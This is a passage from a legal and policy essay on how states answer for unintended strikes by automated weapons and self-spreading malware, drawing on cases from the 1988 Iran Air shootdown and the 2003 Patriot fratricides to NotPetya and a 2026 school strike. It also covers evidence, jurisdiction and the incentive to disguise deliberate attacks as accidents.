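Aliyev had demanded an admission, compensation and punishment for those responsible. JAMnews' *Deal on Azerbaijani plane downed by Russian air defences* concludes that he got the first two and dropped the third. Russian investigators had already closed their criminal case. A Russian insurer had paid the airline about 1 billion roubles for the aircraft and paid victims and families 358 million, which Azerbaijan had refused to treat as compensation from the Russian state. JAMnews suspects the settlement partly formalised these payments. By July the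 two countries were preparing to restore direct flights, The Moscow Times reported.

### Patriot batteries that fired on allies

Automation played the largest part in two accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In one, on 23 March, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, because its criteria for that class were too broad. The battery received no signal identifying the jet as friendly. Its crew thought they were the target, had about a minute to decide, and fired.

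On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy Hornet near Karbala and killed the pilot. In Paul Scharre's account, false tracks on the radar looked like an incoming ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers made ready but did not order anyone to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired by itself once the launchers were ready.

Of these accidents, the Patriot's shooting down of a British aircraft most closely resembles an unintended engagement by an autonomous system, although the Patriot followed fixed rules and had learned nothing from data. American reviewers later criticised the system's largely automatic operation and the army's training of crews to trust the software. British investigators blamed factors including the classification criteria, the crew's training and the rules of engagement. Neither government announced a prosecution, and Britain made no public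 claim against the United States.

That restraint is weak evidence about the law, because allies commonly waive claims for each other's military losses, as NATO members do in their agreement on forces stationed abroad. The dead were also combatants, so the ban on attacking civilians did not apply. However, the Patriot cases show that an army may respond to a software error by correcting its software and procedures without treating anyone as culpable.

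### Weapons that crossed a border

On 9 March 2022, an Indian cruise missile flew about 120 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. Two days later, India's defence ministry blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance and called the incident "deeply regrettable". Pakistan asked for a joint investigation, which India refused. In August, India dismissed three air force officers after its own inquiry found that they had not followed standard procedures. Pakistan rejected the inquiry as inadequate. India has not announced any payment.

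No one had ordered an attack, just as no one orders one when an armed drone takes off from its depot by itself. Even so, in public India neither denied that the launch was its own act nor invoked force majeure. Within five months, the explanation also changed from a "technical malfunction" to a failure by the holders of named posts in a chain of command. That change matters for claims about machines.

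A case later that year more closely resembles the bus in State B. On 15 November 2022 a missile killed two people at a grain facility in Przewodów, a Polish village near the Ukrainian border. Polish and NATO officials concluded that it was probably a Ukrainian air-defence missile that had gone astray after being fired at Russian missiles. Ukraine disputed this. NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said that it was not Ukraine's fault and that Russia bore ultimate responsibility because it was waging an illegal war.

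The Ukrainian army's launch of a missile is Ukraine's act under Article 4 of the ILC Articles, and self-defence against Russia does not by itself justify harm to Poland. Poland made a political judgement not to press the point against a country it was helping to defend itself.

When a drone crashed in a field near Tartu in August 2025, Estonian officials thought it was probably Ukrainian and that Russian jamming had diverted it, and they blamed Russia. Governments have been much less forgiving of Russian drones. When about 20 entered Poland on the night of 9 September 2025, Russia said it had not planned to hit targets there, and Belarus said that jamming had made the drones lose their way. Poland called the incursion deliberate and requested NATO consultations. Romania has repeatedly protested over Russian drones entering its airspace or crashing on its soil during attacks on Ukrainian ports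 across the Danube. Latvia and Lithuania have also found Russian drones on their territory. Russia has not announced compensation for any of these incursions.

Most of these drones fly to coordinates that someone entered before launch, so they are not autonomous in the sense of choosing targets. A drone that did choose its own targets would search for them in whichever country the jamming had sent it to.

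### Code that spread too far

Attack programs that copy themselves fit the definition of an autonomous system better than most of these drones, although they follow fixed instructions. Stuxnet, one such program, infected about 100,000 computers, many of them outside Iran. Journalists and researchers widely believe the United States and Israel made it, but neither country has officially acknowledged doing so. No government brought a claim over the stray infections, probably because the program's built-in limits kept the damage small.

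In June 2017, hackers from Russian military intelligence hid the NotPetya malware in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It spread between computers without further commands and destroyed data wherever it could. Its victims included the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drug maker Merck and even the Russian oil company Rosneft. The White House later put the total damage at about $10 billion.

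In February 2018 Britain, the United States and several allies publicly blamed Russia for the NotPetya cyberattack. The British government condemned its "reckless release", and the White House called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate". Russia denied responsibility and paid no compensation. American prosecutors charged six Russian officers in 2020, but none has stood trial.

Nobody outside Russia knows how far the attackers meant the program to spread. The governments that condemned it did not treat this intent as decisive, because they considered releasing such a program without effective limits wrong in itself. Their wording fits a standard of carelessness better than strict liability, although a government can call an act reckless for emphasis without thinking that the law requires recklessness.

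### A school in Minab

No government appears to have officially attributed an unintended strike to autonomy or AI. People have most suspected such a cause in the American strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran. The strike killed more than 100 children.

American planners use Palantir's Maven Smart System to plan strikes in one program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. The system also draws on large language models such as Anthropic's Claude. But Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites unnamed sources who blamed people rather than AI. Satellite images showed that the site had gained new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers who did not compare these images with older ones had little reason to doubt that it was still part of a military base.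 Reuters (2026) also reported, citing two sources, that outdated targeting data may have been the cause.

Later reports make the Minab school strike look less like an honest mistake. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings in the Pentagon's targeting software to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). As on the *Vincennes*, people did not act on information in their equipment that would have prevented the attack. Human Rights Watch, in *Iran* (2026), had already argued that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

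Five months after the strike, the United States had not accepted responsibility or released its findings, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. *‘They never came home’* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, reports that a civil court in Tehran held its first hearing for the families in November.

The United States responded very differently to an earlier strike based on bad data. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had misidentified the building, and its databases still listed the embassy at an old address. The United States apologised, made a voluntary humanitarian payment of $4.5 million to the families and the injured, and later paid $28 million for the building. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. The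 mistakes were similar, but Washington wanted good relations with China, a nuclear power, and was at war with Iran.

### How often payment came without admission

The table leaves out the stray drones and Stuxnet, over which nobody is known to have paid.

| Incident | Who or what decided to attack | What the state acknowledged | Payment | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | The captain, against correct data | The shooting, with regret | $61.8 million to heirs | None |
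| Chinese embassy, 1999 | Planners using old data | A mistake, with an apology | $32.5 million | One dismissal, six reprimands |
| Patriots, 2003 | Software misclassified the Tornado and its crew fired; the other battery fired automatically | Errors | No public payment between states | No prosecution announced |
| Flight 752, 2020 | An operator | Human error | $150,000 offered per victim | Ten convictions |
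| NotPetya, 2017 | A self-spreading program | Nothing | None | Six people charged abroad |
| Indian missile, 2022 | Nobody, by India's account | An accidental launch, with regret | None announced | Three dismissals |
| Azerbaijan Airlines 8243, 2024 | Undisclosed | "Unintended operation" of its air defences | Agreed, amount unpublished | None announced |
| Minab school, 2026 | People using targeting software | No responsibility, as of July 2026 | None announced | None announced |

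Governments paid or offered money for deaths in four of these eight cases, without conceding a breach of international law in any of the four. Azerbaijan came closest to getting such an admission, but the agreed text describes what the air-defence system did and does not address whether Russia broke any rule.

Iran and Russia both pleaded error and still agreed to pay, which supporters of strict responsibility can cite as a sign that an honest mistake does not excuse a state. The payments are weak evidence of a customary rule, though, because custom requires a belief in a legal duty, and these governments took care to disclaim one. Calling a payment humanitarian, or adding a clause that it sets no precedent, makes it almost useless as evidence that the payer thought it owed the money. Such a payment is also poor evidence that the payer thought it owed nothing, since lawyers would ask for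 the same clause whether they feared losing or expected to win.

### What the record supports

The best support for the reasonable-care view comes from the governments' statements of 1988, which concerned a crew that thought it had minutes to save its ship. Those statements do not apply easily to Minab, where planners chose a building in advance.

Regojo Montero proposes a middle position, in which a state remains responsible for a reasonable mistake but owes less for it than for a careless one. This would keep the clarity of a strict rule and still give armies a reason to take care. The payments do not follow such a scale. The United States paid about $249,000 per Iranian victim for a mistake it defended as reasonable, while Iran offered $150,000 per victim for an attack that its own prosecutor called careless and reckless. Their size seems to depend more on the two governments' relations,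 and on what else they want to settle, than on how careful the attacking state was.

Hardly any of these incidents help in choosing between the strict reading and the reasonable-care reading, because few of the states involved had done everything feasible to avoid the mistake. The *Vincennes* crew misread their own instruments. Iran left its airspace open above a battery that was expecting cruise missiles. India's officers broke procedure, and American planners reportedly ignored warnings. On the known facts, most of these states would probably have been in breach under either reading. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado may have the best claim to an honest and reasonable mistake, but an army is responsible for its software as well as its crews, and the software's criteria were at fault.

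State A's attack on the bus is therefore harder than any case governments have had to settle. In the real cases, except perhaps the second Patriot accident and the Indian launch, an investigator could also ask what a particular person saw and believed.

Governments that blamed a machine have so far not openly claimed that the malfunction released them from responsibility. Putin cited technical faults and promised compensation in the same meeting, according to RFE/RL. This is some evidence against a special excuse for machine malfunctions, though two or three cases are too few to establish a custom.

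If State A followed the 1996 settlement, it would express deep regret, pay the passengers' families about a quarter of a million dollars for each victim, and insist on a clause saying that the agreement sets no precedent. The families would be paid without having to prove what went wrong inside the drone. But a government with a similar claim later could not rely on the agreement, and no court would have decided whether a state that takes care still breaks the law when its weapon hits the wrong target.

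## Proving what the machine did and finding a court

A settlement like the one in 1996 is possible only if the state admits the weapon was its own. The United States never denied firing at the Iranian airliner, but Russia still denies releasing NotPetya. If State A denies the drone was its own, or admits it but insists it took every care, State B needs evidence and a court with jurisdiction.

If State A is responsible regardless of fault, State B mainly has to prove who launched the drone. If State A is responsible only for carelessness, State B must also show what the drone was set to do and why it went wrong. A prosecutor must prove all of this and also what a particular person knew.

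### Four questions and who holds the evidence

| Question | Main evidence | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Whose drone was it? | Wreckage, serial numbers, radar tracks, satellite images | The victim state, its allies, private investigators |
| Who launched it? | Orders, control-station logs, intercepted radio traffic, photographs of the launcher | The launching army, foreign intelligence services |
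| What was it set to do? | Target profile, perimeter, operating mode, software version | The launching army |
| Why did it err? | Recorded sensor data, the model, its training data and test records | The launching army and its contractors |

State B has the wreckage because the drone crashed on its territory. Serial numbers can identify the manufacturer, but many armies buy the same drones, and an enemy can capture one and launch it. State B therefore also needs a radar track or satellite image showing the launch site.

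The investigation into flight MH17 shows how much such evidence can establish. Investigators identified the type of missile partly from fragments, and used photographs and videos posted online to trace the launcher to a Russian army brigade. But when they suspended their work in February 2023, more than eight years after the crash, they still could not identify the crew or say why it fired.

An attack program leaves no physical debris, so investigators compare its code, the servers it used and the timing of its activity with earlier attacks. In the NotPetya case, American prosecutors pointed to code that the accused Russian unit had used before, and to servers linked to its intrusion into the World Anti-Doping Agency. The Tallinn Manual warns that tracing an operation to a government's computers is usually not enough to attribute it to that state, since somebody else may have taken them over.

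AI may weaken this method. Investigators also recognise attackers by their coding style, language and working habits, and the Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank, argues that a model trained on worldwide data makes these traits less distinct. But the company that runs an AI agent may keep detailed records. Australia learned of the Medicare intrusion from OpenAI, whose staff had found it in stored records of past agent runs.

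Outsiders can rarely tell from wreckage what a drone was set to do. In 2021 a UN panel on Libya reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, had been among the weapons used against retreating fighters. The manufacturer replied that an operator has to choose the target. The published evidence does not show whether the drones were operating autonomously.

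The cause of an error is the hardest fact to establish, because the best evidence is what the drone's sensors recorded in its last seconds. A drone that explodes on impact destroys that record, so the data survives only if engineers had designed the drone years earlier to transmit it before impact.

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) scores eleven cyber operations that governments or security companies had already traced to states. It rates, from 0 to 1, how well an outside body could review a log of each action. One operation scored 0.70, and no other scored more than 0.35. The scores are the researchers' illustrative estimates, and they gave the lowest score wherever public reports had no information. The low scores therefore reflect how little outsiders know about the logs, and some of these states may have kept good ones.

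### Opaque models and secret files

Gaeta distinguishes two "black boxes", the secrecy of military operations and the opacity of learned software. They need different remedies.

A learned model is a very long list of numbers adjusted during training. Engineers can read every number without finding a rule such as "a box on the roof means a radar vehicle", so a commander, or even the programmer, may be unable to explain a particular decision.

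Engineers can still experiment on the model. If State A kept the exact version of the software and the drone's sensor images, they can rerun the software on those images. Suppose they also test it on 200 pictures of buses with rooftop air-conditioning units, and it classifies 180 of them as radar vehicles, but only six after they erase the units from the pictures. Even without an explanation of the model's inner workings, the court has good evidence of what causes the error and can ask whether reasonable tests would have included such buses.

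The experiment is less informative if the error came from an unusual combination of light, angle and background, or if nobody kept the software version that was on the drone. Even then, a court can judge the tests that State A ran, the limits it set and its reaction to earlier misfires without knowing how the model reached its decision.

Secrecy is a separate problem, because an army may know exactly why its drone failed and decline to say. Gaeta points out that international law contains no precise duty to publish information about military operations. Armies also have legitimate reasons for secrecy. If State A published its target profile, State C would learn how to disguise its radars. State A can also claim that nobody can explain its software while refusing to let others examine it.

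### Tracing on three levels

Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, propose a more orderly way to trace cyber operations by autonomous systems. They present their starting point, the Tripartite Attribution Framework, as an existing scheme, but cite no separate publication that sets it out. The idea of levels is older. Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan, two scholars of cyber conflict, described tactical, operational and strategic levels in 2015. The levels in the 2026 paper are:

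- *Technical.* Whose system acted? Several independent pieces of forensic evidence have to point to the same state.
- *Operational.* Who deployed it? A deployment record has to identify the unit or commander that configured and activated the system.
- *Command.* Did the commander who authorised the deployment know, or should the commander have known, what kind of acts the system would carry out, and fail to take reasonable measures? This is the test in Article 28 of the Rome Statute.

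Proving one level does not prove the next. Malik and colleagues applied the scheme to Stuxnet, NotPetya and Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign that gained lasting access to American infrastructure networks. They rated the technical evidence strong for Stuxnet, conclusive for NotPetya and weak for Volt Typhoon. In all three cases, the public record was not enough to prove the operational or command level.

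This finding is useful for showing how soon public evidence runs out, but it rests on three well-known operations and the researchers' own ratings. It is also a poor test of autonomy, because Microsoft, which exposed Volt Typhoon, described hackers who typed many of their commands by hand.

In the rest of the paper, Malik and colleagues propose adding a level of democratic review. A government would have to notify a legislative committee within 72 hours of authorising an offensive autonomous cyber operation that might affect civilian infrastructure. They examined the laws governing oversight committees in six countries and concluded that at most one system, the US congressional intelligence committees, could lawfully receive such a notice today. The proposal relies on committees questioning officials in closed session to expose false notices, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody has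 tested this directly. State B would not receive the notice, but a dated record would exist outside the army.

The three levels cover who was responsible but not why the system erred. This omission matters little for a deliberate attack, but in the bus case State A might admit that the drone was its own and name the commander, leaving only the cause in dispute. The operational level also requires more proof than the law of state responsibility does. Under Article 4 of the ILC Articles, State B has to show that State A's army launched the drone, but not which unit did so.

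### How the International Court of Justice treats missing evidence

In the *Corfu Channel* case, Britain faced the same difficulty as State B, since most of the evidence was in Albania. The International Court of Justice (1949) examined Britain's three accusations separately. Britain offered hardly any evidence that Albania had laid the mines itself, so the Court set that claim aside. To prove that Yugoslavia had laid them with Albania's help, Britain called a naval officer who said he had seen crews load mines onto two Yugoslav ships. The Court found this insufficient because such a serious charge required greater certainty.

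Britain won on its last accusation, that Albania must have known about the mines. The Court refused to shift the burden of proof merely because Albania controlled the waters, but it held that a state in that position may have to give an explanation and cannot simply reply that it knows nothing. Because the victim often cannot obtain direct proof, the Court allowed it "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", provided the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt.

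Court-appointed experts then travelled to the Albanian coast. They estimated that laying the mines had taken at least two hours, and the nearest mine was only 500 metres from the shore. On a moonless night they sent out a small ship without lights, and observers at one of the lookout posts saw and heard it. The judges also noted that Albania had protested angrily when Britain swept the channel, but had neither protested against the minefield nor opened an investigation.

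In *Dissenting opinion by Judge Krylov*, the Soviet judge doubted that indirect evidence could ever establish a state's responsibility. The majority's approach has prevailed, and it would help State B. If State A grounded its drones the day after the attack, changed their software a week later and refused to release any records, a court could infer that State A had found a fault. But the court should be careful about drawing that inference from the software change, because a state may delay repairs if it expects a court to treat them as an admission of fault. American courts exclude evidence of later repairs as proof of negligence for this reason, but the International Court of Justice has no such rule.

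The Court has been much more lenient about military secrets. In *Corfu Channel*, Britain withheld naval orders on grounds of secrecy, and the judges drew no conclusion from the refusal. In *Bosnian Genocide*, Serbia produced minutes of its defence council with passages blacked out, and the Court neither demanded the full text nor shifted the burden of proof. A claimant can ask for a drone's test records, but these cases give it little reason to expect that the other side will lose the case by refusing.

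### The case for moving the burden

Some writers propose a stronger remedy. They would require the state whose computers launched a cyber-attack to prove that it was not responsible, because that state has better access to the facts. Chen, Coco and colleagues, a group of Chinese and European lawyers, conclude in *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025) that this is not established law. The requirement would also be unfair in many cases, since hackers route attacks through hijacked machines without the owners' knowledge.

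The argument for shifting the burden of proof is much stronger when the state has deployed a weapon. State A chose the drone, set its limits and decided what it would record. If missing records counted against State A, it would have a reason to make and keep them. Courts have already shifted the burden in comparable situations. The European Court of Human Rights requires governments to explain deaths in custody, because only their officials know what happened. In 2022 the International Court of Justice required Uganda, which had occupied the Congolese district of Ituri, to prove that particular injuries there had not resulted from its failures as the occupying power.

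The burden of proof should shift to State A only after State B has proved that State A launched the drone. Otherwise, an enemy could fire a captured drone at a bus and leave State A to prove its innocence.

Nayak and colleagues have drafted a treaty clause that comes close to this for cyber weapons. A state that authorised an autonomous system would be responsible for the harm it did unless the state proved both that human control of the system had met a set standard and that the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed limits. The second condition is a mistake for accidents like the bus. A drone that leaves its perimeter has arguably acted outside its limits, so the clause would give State A a defence when its weapon strayed. A better clause would require State A to prove that its testing, safeguards and reaction were reasonable.

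Shifting the burden of proof would force states to reveal military secrets or lose the case. Nayak and colleagues suggest sealed submissions, which international criminal tribunals already use, but they also want a rule against claims that rest on classified evidence the accused state cannot test. The same objection applies to a defence that rests on secret evidence State B cannot test. The Court could follow the precedent of the experts who visited Albania and appoint engineers to run State A's software on pictures of buses and report the results without publishing the software.

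Lawyers also disagree about how certain State B must be before it acts outside a court. Many favour a sliding scale, in which a harsher response requires stronger proof. The European members of the group that wrote the 2025 report think that international law sets no fixed standard, and that a state that retaliates against the wrong country may itself be breaking the law. The Chinese members think that some minimum standard applies before any response outside a court.

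### Consent to the International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have consented. They can consent after a dispute begins, or each may already have made a general declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction. Fewer than half of the UN's members have a declaration in force, and among the permanent members of the Security Council only the United Kingdom has one. The United States withdrew its declaration in the 1980s because of the *Nicaragua* case.

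Many declarations also contain exceptions. In 1999 India shot down a Pakistani naval aircraft, and Pakistan sued. The Court dismissed the case without ruling on whether the attack was lawful, because India's declaration excluded disputes with other Commonwealth members. India also excludes disputes connected with armed conflict.

Consent may also come from a treaty that sends disputes about its meaning to the Court, as in the case over Flight 752. But the Geneva Conventions and Additional Protocol I contain no such clause, and aviation treaties do not cover a bus. Unless State A agrees or has made a suitable declaration, State B cannot bring the case, however good its evidence is.

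A state that wins its case may still wait decades for compensation. Albania refused to pay what the Court ordered in 1949, and the two governments settled for 2 million dollars only in 1992, after communist rule in Albania had ended.

State B could also ask for an investigation instead of a judgment. Additional Protocol I created a standing commission of experts to investigate alleged serious violations of the law of armed conflict. The commission could examine a drone's logs, but it too needs both states' consent. It did not carry out its first investigation until 2017, after an explosion killed a member of an international monitoring patrol in eastern Ukraine.

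### The reach of the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court does not need State A's consent if the crime took place on the territory of a member state. If State B is a member, the court could try State A's commander even though State A never joined. But the case over the first bus would probably fail for lack of intent.

Prosecutors at the International Criminal Court published a policy on cyber-enabled crimes in December 2025. CADE's *International Criminal Court issues policy clarifying treatment of cyber-enabled crimes* explains that the policy applies existing crimes to acts that people commit with computers, without enlarging the court's jurisdiction. According to the American Society of International Law, the prosecutors commit to improving how they collect, authenticate and preserve digital evidence. They also recognise that they need to understand how autonomous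 AI affects responsibility. The court's bar association, the ICCBA, had complained that the draft included too little about opaque and semi-autonomous systems.

The policy does not remove the practical obstacles. Just Security's *Securing Justice for Cyber-Enabled International Crimes* points out that attackers work in secret and erase their tracks, and that evidence may be in several countries. When the article appeared, three recent treaties that would help countries investigate together and share evidence had been signed but were not yet in force. Jordan Murphy, in a comment on the ICC Forum, adds that a commander could blame rogue software or an unforeseeable departure from the plan. To rebut this, prosecutors would need a detailed technical analysis of the weapon, which would strain an office with limited resources.

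Just Security notes that tampering with evidence is easier to prosecute than a complex cyber-attack. The Rome Statute makes such tampering an offence, so an officer who deleted a drone's logs to obstruct the court could be convicted of it even if nobody could be convicted of the attack.

### Suing a state in national courts

The passengers' families could sue State A in State B's courts, but state immunity usually prevents one country's courts from judging another's military acts. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by allowing claims over atrocities that German forces committed in the Second World War. The Court rejected the argument that the gravity of the crimes removed immunity, so the families are unlikely to overcome it in a case about an accident.

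Some countries make exceptions to state immunity, but these can distort the claims that victims bring. Canadian law lets victims sue states that the government has listed as supporters of terrorism. Families of people killed on Flight 752 won 107 million Canadian dollars in an Ontario court, but the judge had to find that the attack was an intentional act of terrorism, so the families would have lost if they had accepted that the missile crew made a mistake.

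The families could also sue in State A's own courts, where foreign state immunity does not apply but domestic rules may protect the army. After the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner, relatives sued the United States and the companies that built the ship's Aegis system. In 1992 an American appeals court dismissed the case because federal law bars claims arising from combat, and it extended that protection to the companies. The court therefore did not have to consider how well Aegis had worked or how clearly it had presented its data.

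In 2022 a district court in The Hague went further. It held the Netherlands liable for bombing a compound in Afghanistan in 2007, because the government had not adequately explained why it considered the buildings a military target. If a court in State A took this approach, the army would lose unless it justified the drone's attack, and the families would not need its secret files to win.

### Armies that investigate themselves

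Usually, only the army that launched an attack sees the logs soon afterward. It can order crews to testify, and it can recover and test the software within days. Investigators of the Patriot accidents found the faulty classification criteria because they had this access. But an army has reasons to stop looking once it finds a low-ranking culprit or a convenient technical fault, and it decides what to publish. India kept control of the inquiry after its missile strayed, as did the United States after the Minab school strike.

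A court that cannot rule on an attack can sometimes still rule on whether the state investigated it properly. In 2009 a German colonel in Afghanistan ordered an air strike on two stolen fuel tankers, which killed many civilians. German prosecutors closed the case because the colonel had believed that only insurgents were present. A father who had lost two sons complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which in 2021 reviewed the German inquiry and found it adequate. The judges did not require a conviction, but they examined whether the prosecutors had established the facts.

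Prompt investigation is more important when a weapon is autonomous, because a routine software update can overwrite the version that made the error. A duty to investigate, such as the one in the GGE on LAWS draft, has little value if the records are gone. Armies could automatically preserve the model, settings and sensor data after every suspected misfire, and give a copy to an office outside the chain of command. State A could do this without a treaty or the consent of any other state.

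## Whether weak accountability invites deniable or escalating use

Some critics of autonomous weapons fear that weak accountability does more harm than leaving victims uncompensated. A government might attack on purpose and blame the machine, or take risks that lead to a war nobody wanted. They fear this because State B's government must decide, perhaps within hours, whether State A meant to attack it, even though State A may have deleted its drone's records and State B may never find a court that can hear its claim. Other governments will also notice what State A got away with.

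### Two ways to disown an attack

A government whose drone has destroyed a bus abroad can deny that the drone was its own, or admit that it was and call the attack an accident.

A state can deny owning a weapon as long as nobody can trace it. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) suggests that AI could make tracing harder by enabling sophisticated cyber-attacks or disinformation that conceals who carried out an attack. Autonomy itself makes less difference, because although an autonomous drone needs no radio link that could lead investigators to a control station, it leaves the same wreckage as a drone with a human operator.

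Autonomy matters much more when a government claims an attack was an accident. If a pilot bombs the wrong country, investigators can ask who gave the order and what the pilot saw, but if software chose the target, the government can truthfully say that no person did. Any evidence of hidden intent, such as a deliberately careless setting, is in files that the attacking army controls.

The law also treats these denials differently. If State A pleads accident, it concedes that the drone was its own, so the plea protects it from a claim only if the law requires no more than reasonable care.

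A denial can be useful even when hardly anyone believes it. In their 2018 article *Grey is the New Black*, the intelligence historians Rory Cormac and Richard Aldrich called this "implausible deniability" and argued that many covert operations are open secrets. In March 2014 Russia denied that the unmarked soldiers in Crimea were its own. Few governments believed the denial, and President Putin admitted the soldiers' role the next month.

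A state that is attacked covertly sometimes helps to keep the attack secret. In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson describes how Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones during the Korean War. Washington knew but kept quiet, because publicity could have created pressure for a wider war.

This research can cover only operations that eventually came to light, and it mostly concerns governments that denied taking part at all. But a victim that wants to avoid war may also have reasons to accept a doubtful claim that an attack was an accident. Azerbaijan settled for a text about the "unintended operation" of Russian air defences and never got the punishments it had demanded.

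### How autonomy could make accidents convenient

Suppose State A wants to frighten neutral State B into closing a port to State C's ships. If it sends crewed jets, many people will know about the order, and State B may capture a pilot. If it instead sends loitering drones to hunt radar vehicles near the border, it can set the edge of their operating area very close to State B, lower the confidence threshold for an attack, and leave out the feature that shuts a drone down when it loses track of its position. When a drone eventually crosses the border, State A can express regret and point out that nobody ordered an attack on State B.

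Weak accountability probably leads to lax limits more often than to deliberate, deniable attacks. State A may have no wish to harm State B but still set a wide perimeter so that its drones can find more radars. Its army benefits from the loose limits while people across the border bear most of the risk, which economists call moral hazard. If State A faces few consequences for accidents, it has little reason to tighten the limits.

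A government may want its rivals to think it could lose control. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in 1960 about the "threat that leaves something to chance", in which a country frightens its opponent by creating a danger neither side fully controls. Handing decisions to a machine is one way to do this. In a wargame that Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues ran at the American research institute RAND for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), players changed how autonomous their weapons were to show resolve.

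Recent experimental work by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz also suggests that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over carrying them out, according to the summary in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). The work examined how people judge threats in a survey, so it does not show that any government has set loose limits on its weapons to make its threats more credible.

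### Whom the public blames

Leaders would find the accident excuse more attractive if it also protected them at home. In 2015 the political scientist James Igoe Walsh published a survey experiment on whom people hold responsible when a military mission fails or kills civilians. Respondents still blamed political and military leaders when the weapon was autonomous, and they also blamed the people who had designed and programmed it.

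The results of a later study, *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025), at first seem to conflict with the earlier findings. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer ran three survey experiments on a representative sample of the American public. They varied how much of a drone's operation was autonomous and asked, among other things, how much respondents blamed the operator for a mistake that killed civilians. The more autonomous the drone was, the less respondents blamed the operator.

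The results are compatible, because Zwald and colleagues measured blame for the operator while Walsh also asked about leaders. Autonomy may move blame away from the soldier without protecting the president who approved the weapon. However, both studies used brief, invented stories. In a real case, officials would give their own account of what went wrong, and the victims' government would dispute it. The respondents also did not have to judge whether a government that claimed an accident was lying.

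### What the excuse costs

A state that pleads accident has to admit that it lost control of a weapon. Its enemies learn that the weapon can fail, and they will try to find out how. Foreign buyers may cancel orders, and allies may refuse to host the weapon.

The plea that a strike was an error may also turn voters against the weapon. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a survey experiment on a large sample of Americans, found that attitudes to autonomous weapons depended heavily on whether people thought they made more errors than weapons under human control. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a preregistered experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, found that information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had similar effects in all four countries. It made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist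 group or an aggressive state. Both experiments tested opinions about hypothetical weapons, so they cannot show how much support a government would lose after a real accident.

The victim may also retaliate despite a claim of accident. Poland readily treated a stray Ukrainian missile as an accident, but called an incursion by Russian drones deliberate. Claims of accident seem to work best between friendly states, which have the least reason to attack each other on purpose.

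Commanders also have reasons to want reliable weapons. A drone that hits a bus instead of a radar has failed its mission, and the next one might hit its own side. Soldiers can be wary of uncrewed weapons for this reason. Brookings' *Trust but verify* describes a 2017 study by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald, who found that troops under fire trusted crewed aircraft more than drones. Drone operators disputed the finding.

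Finally, it is hard to stage a believable accident that achieves anything. If a stray drone from State A destroys the one radar station State B has been using to track State A's aircraft, State B will not believe it was an accident. An accident is easier to believe if the drone destroys a bus, but that gains State A little beyond spreading fear.

These are good reasons to doubt that governments will often disguise attacks as malfunctions, but they are weaker against the moral hazard argument. A commander wants drones that reliably hit the enemy, which is different from wanting drones that reliably spare people in a neighbouring country. Tight limits protect those people but may mean the drones destroy fewer radars, so an army that cares a great deal about reliability can still set its limits too loosely.

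### How the excuse wears out

Suppose that over ten years, State A's drones strike State B six times by accident and four times deliberately. At first nobody accepts pleas of accident easily, and State A usually wants State B to know that a deliberate strike was a warning, so it calls only one of those four an accident. It also truthfully pleads accident for the six real ones. State B therefore hears seven pleas, one of which is false. If State B knew these figures, it should think there was a 14 per cent chance that a strike State A called an accident was deliberate.

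In one scenario, State A says that a strike by its autonomous system was an accident, and State B protests, accepts an apology and does not retaliate. State A learns that the excuse works and starts to call every deliberate strike an accident. It also carries out more of them, because each one now has so few consequences.

| Stage | Real accidents | Deliberate strikes | Deliberate strikes called accidents | Chance that an "accident" was deliberate |
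|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the plea is known to work | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 in 7, or 14% |
| State A pleads accident every time | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 in 10, or 40% |
| State A also strikes more often | 6 | 9 | 9 | 9 in 15, or 60% |

The number of real accidents has not changed, but the probability State B can reasonably assign to a plea being honest has fallen from 86 to 40 per cent.

State B's response depends on which error it considers worse. If it thinks retaliating for an accident would be as bad as ignoring a deliberate attack, it should retaliate whenever a strike is more likely deliberate than accidental. It therefore holds back when the probability of a deliberate attack is 14 or 40 per cent, but at 60 per cent it retaliates after every strike, including the six accidents.

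Once State B retaliates every time, State A has little reason to disguise its attacks, and it carries out fewer of them. The two states may settle near the point where State B is undecided about whether to retaliate, with about as many deliberate strikes as accidents. This limits how often State A can use the excuse of an accident, which partly answers the fear that governments will abuse it endlessly. But it also harms honest states. When State A really does lose control of a drone, State B now sees an even chance that the claim is false.

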